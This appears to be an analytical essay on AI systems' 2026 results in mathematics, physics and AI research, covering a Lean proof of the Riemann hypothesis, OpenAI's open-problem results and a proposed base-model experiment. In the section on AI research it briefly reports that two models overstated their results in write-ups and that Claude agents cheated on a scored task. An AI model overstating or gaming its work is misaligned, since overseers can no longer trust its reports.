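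On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge did not publish a version for people to read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of such a version at about 60,000 pages.

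The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles and proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independent programs had also checked the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an invalid proof.

Claude's share of the achievement is harder to determine. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone, since an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by Alpöge's own account, he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.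 Claude had also produced new results about the zeta function in August, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product of a staff member's request.

Marcus's point makes the proof weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. But Alpöge had been interested in the problem since he was a student and solved it only with Claude's help, so the model must have added something that a leading expert lacked. Some of what it added was surely labour, since no person could write 17 million lines of Lean in a few months.

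*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If he is right, the model may have gone beyond any single expert partly by combining what many experts knew. Mathematicians will have to work through the proof to find out how much of it is new.

### Results from a single prompt

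OpenAI's October release is better evidence of what a model can do without expert guidance. The company reported progress on 372 open problems. Almost all of the results came from one AI agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of them. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

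The model attempted about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had not solved and made progress on roughly one in eleven.

A model that gave the most popular expert opinion would have been wrong about one of the questions that OpenAI's results settled. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and researchers have looked for the lowest possible exponent since the late 1960s. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that it was 2. OpenAI's proofs from October and November established that it is 9/4, so doubling n multiplies the work by at least about 4.8, not 4.

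### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

In another case, experts had guessed the right answer, but nobody could prove it. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, concerns polynomials that take n bits as input and give a value between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial has degree d and its variance does not shrink towards zero, some bit must have an influence of at least 1/poly(d) (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). A bit's influence measures how much flipping it tends to change the value.

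The conjecture needs its condition on variance because the average of 1,000 random bits has degree 1 and no single bit affects it much, but its variance is only 0.00025. The conjecture is that a low-degree polynomial can't vary substantially while depending only slightly on every bit. This implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson notes that most researchers had not expected such a speedup to exist.

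*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes how the company found the proof with its own research system, which ran several instances of a non-public Anthropic model. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), the system analysed existing results, proposed approaches and checked intermediate reasoning. It completed a full proof on the third day and then improved it twice, and Lean accepted every version.

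Most experts would have judged correctly whether this conjecture was true, but polling any number of them would not have produced the proof, because the system had to find a long chain of correct steps that nobody had written down.

### More than counterexamples

Developers choose which successes to announce, so a list of famous results could mislead. The pseudonymous blogger djbinder (2026) avoided this problem in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous single-year record was four.

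AI systems do not seem to succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which a program can do by trying candidates until one disproves a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues report a similar share, 21%, for OpenAI's release.

In August, the mathematician Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models could also prove difficult general statements. He did not think they were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because models that fast would then have produced far more results. OpenAI released its 372 results two months later.

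### Physics answers better than the answer key

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The graders had first marked several of these answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

Here the model outperformed its graders, who had not trained it. The graders could still recognize a correct answer when the disagreement led them to recheck. If developers had used the original, uncorrected answer key in training, they would have penalized the model for correct answers.

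The test gives less evidence about how deep the model's ability goes. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, so the model may just make fewer careless mistakes than experts do. A model can do that by cancelling out people's errors, as the chess models did, without knowing anything the best physicist doesn't.

### Weaker results in AI research

Models have done much worse at AI research. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

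In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies.

Better feedback may be one reason AI has done so much better in mathematics. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but no program can check whether a research paper is sound and worth publishing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Epoch AI's task was testable, but the models still did badly. Each test was an experiment that cost money, so they could try far fewer ideas than a model working with Lean. The Claude agents that searched for better weak-to-strong methods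 received numerical scores quickly and did much better, though they also cheated.

Task length alone can't explain the difference, since the Riemann proof took months. Length matters more when errors go unnoticed. If a project requires 100 decisions and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all of them right only 13% of the time. When a checker catches each mistake at once and the model can try again, the same length is much less of a problem.

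A lack of human examples might also hold models back. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better on Epoch AI's task, which is consistent with models depending on what people have written. But they still did not fully solve it, and they may have done better simply because they were newer. The open problems had no published solutions either, but mathematicians publish their arguments step by step, while AI researchers often leave out failed experiments and the reasons for abandoning them. Models may therefore have had much better examples of how to prove a theorem than of how to run a research project.

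Feedback seems the best of these explanations, since it also accounts for when length matters. However, the comparison is rough because the strongest mathematical results came from unreleased models, which may be better at research than the two older models in Epoch AI's main test.

### How search can produce a superhuman result

These results show that a model can do better than the best person whose work it learned from. Karpathy's version of the average-persona view fails for these problems, because no data labeler could have written the answers. But the results don't show that the base models already had the ability. Post-training may have taught it, or the systems may have found the answers through long searches after training.

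Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's model typically used about three hours of computing per result, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. The competition answers in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment averaged about 6,200 tokens, so that many tokens would be enough for about 160 to 3,200 answers of that length. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a workable approach, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The model also has to identify the good attempt, which is much easier with a checker.

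Checking intermediate steps helps even more. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas (smaller results that together give the theorem), and a model proves any one of them on a tenth of its attempts. It would write the whole proof correctly about once in ten billion attempts. If it checks each lemma before starting the next, it needs about ten attempts per lemma, or 100 in total, even though it is no better at proving each one. Someone or something still has to find the right ten lemmas, and Alpöge's guidance may have mattered most there.

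Search is probably less important for the physics results. GPT-6 Astra cost under $3 per problem, so it could make far fewer repeated attempts than OpenAI's mathematical model, whose results cost roughly $100 to $1,000 each, according to Leech and colleagues.

### A comparison with base models

These explanations predict different patterns of results, so developers could test them by giving the same open problems to a finished model and its base model, once with a small computing budget and once with a large one.

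| Main source of the result | Base model, small budget | Finished model, small budget | Base model, large budget | Finished model, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent ability | Solves many, with a suitable prompt | Solves many | Solves many | Solves many |
| Teaching in post-training | Solves few | Solves many | Solves few | Solves many |
| Search at use time | Solves few | Solves few | Solves many | Solves many |

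If only the finished model with the large budget succeeds, both post-training and search contributed. That seems the likeliest outcome for the hardest problems.

The base model would need a few worked examples so that it doesn't fail just because of the format. A separate program should run the search for both models, deciding when to check a step and when to start again. Otherwise, the base model might abandon good approaches too early and fail even if it could do the mathematics. The problems must have been open when pre-training ended, and neither model should have seen a solution since.

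Testing both models on 200 problems would cost between $40,000 and $400,000, at $100 to $1,000 per long search. The large developers could easily afford this, but outsiders don't have the base models, and OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of its October results.
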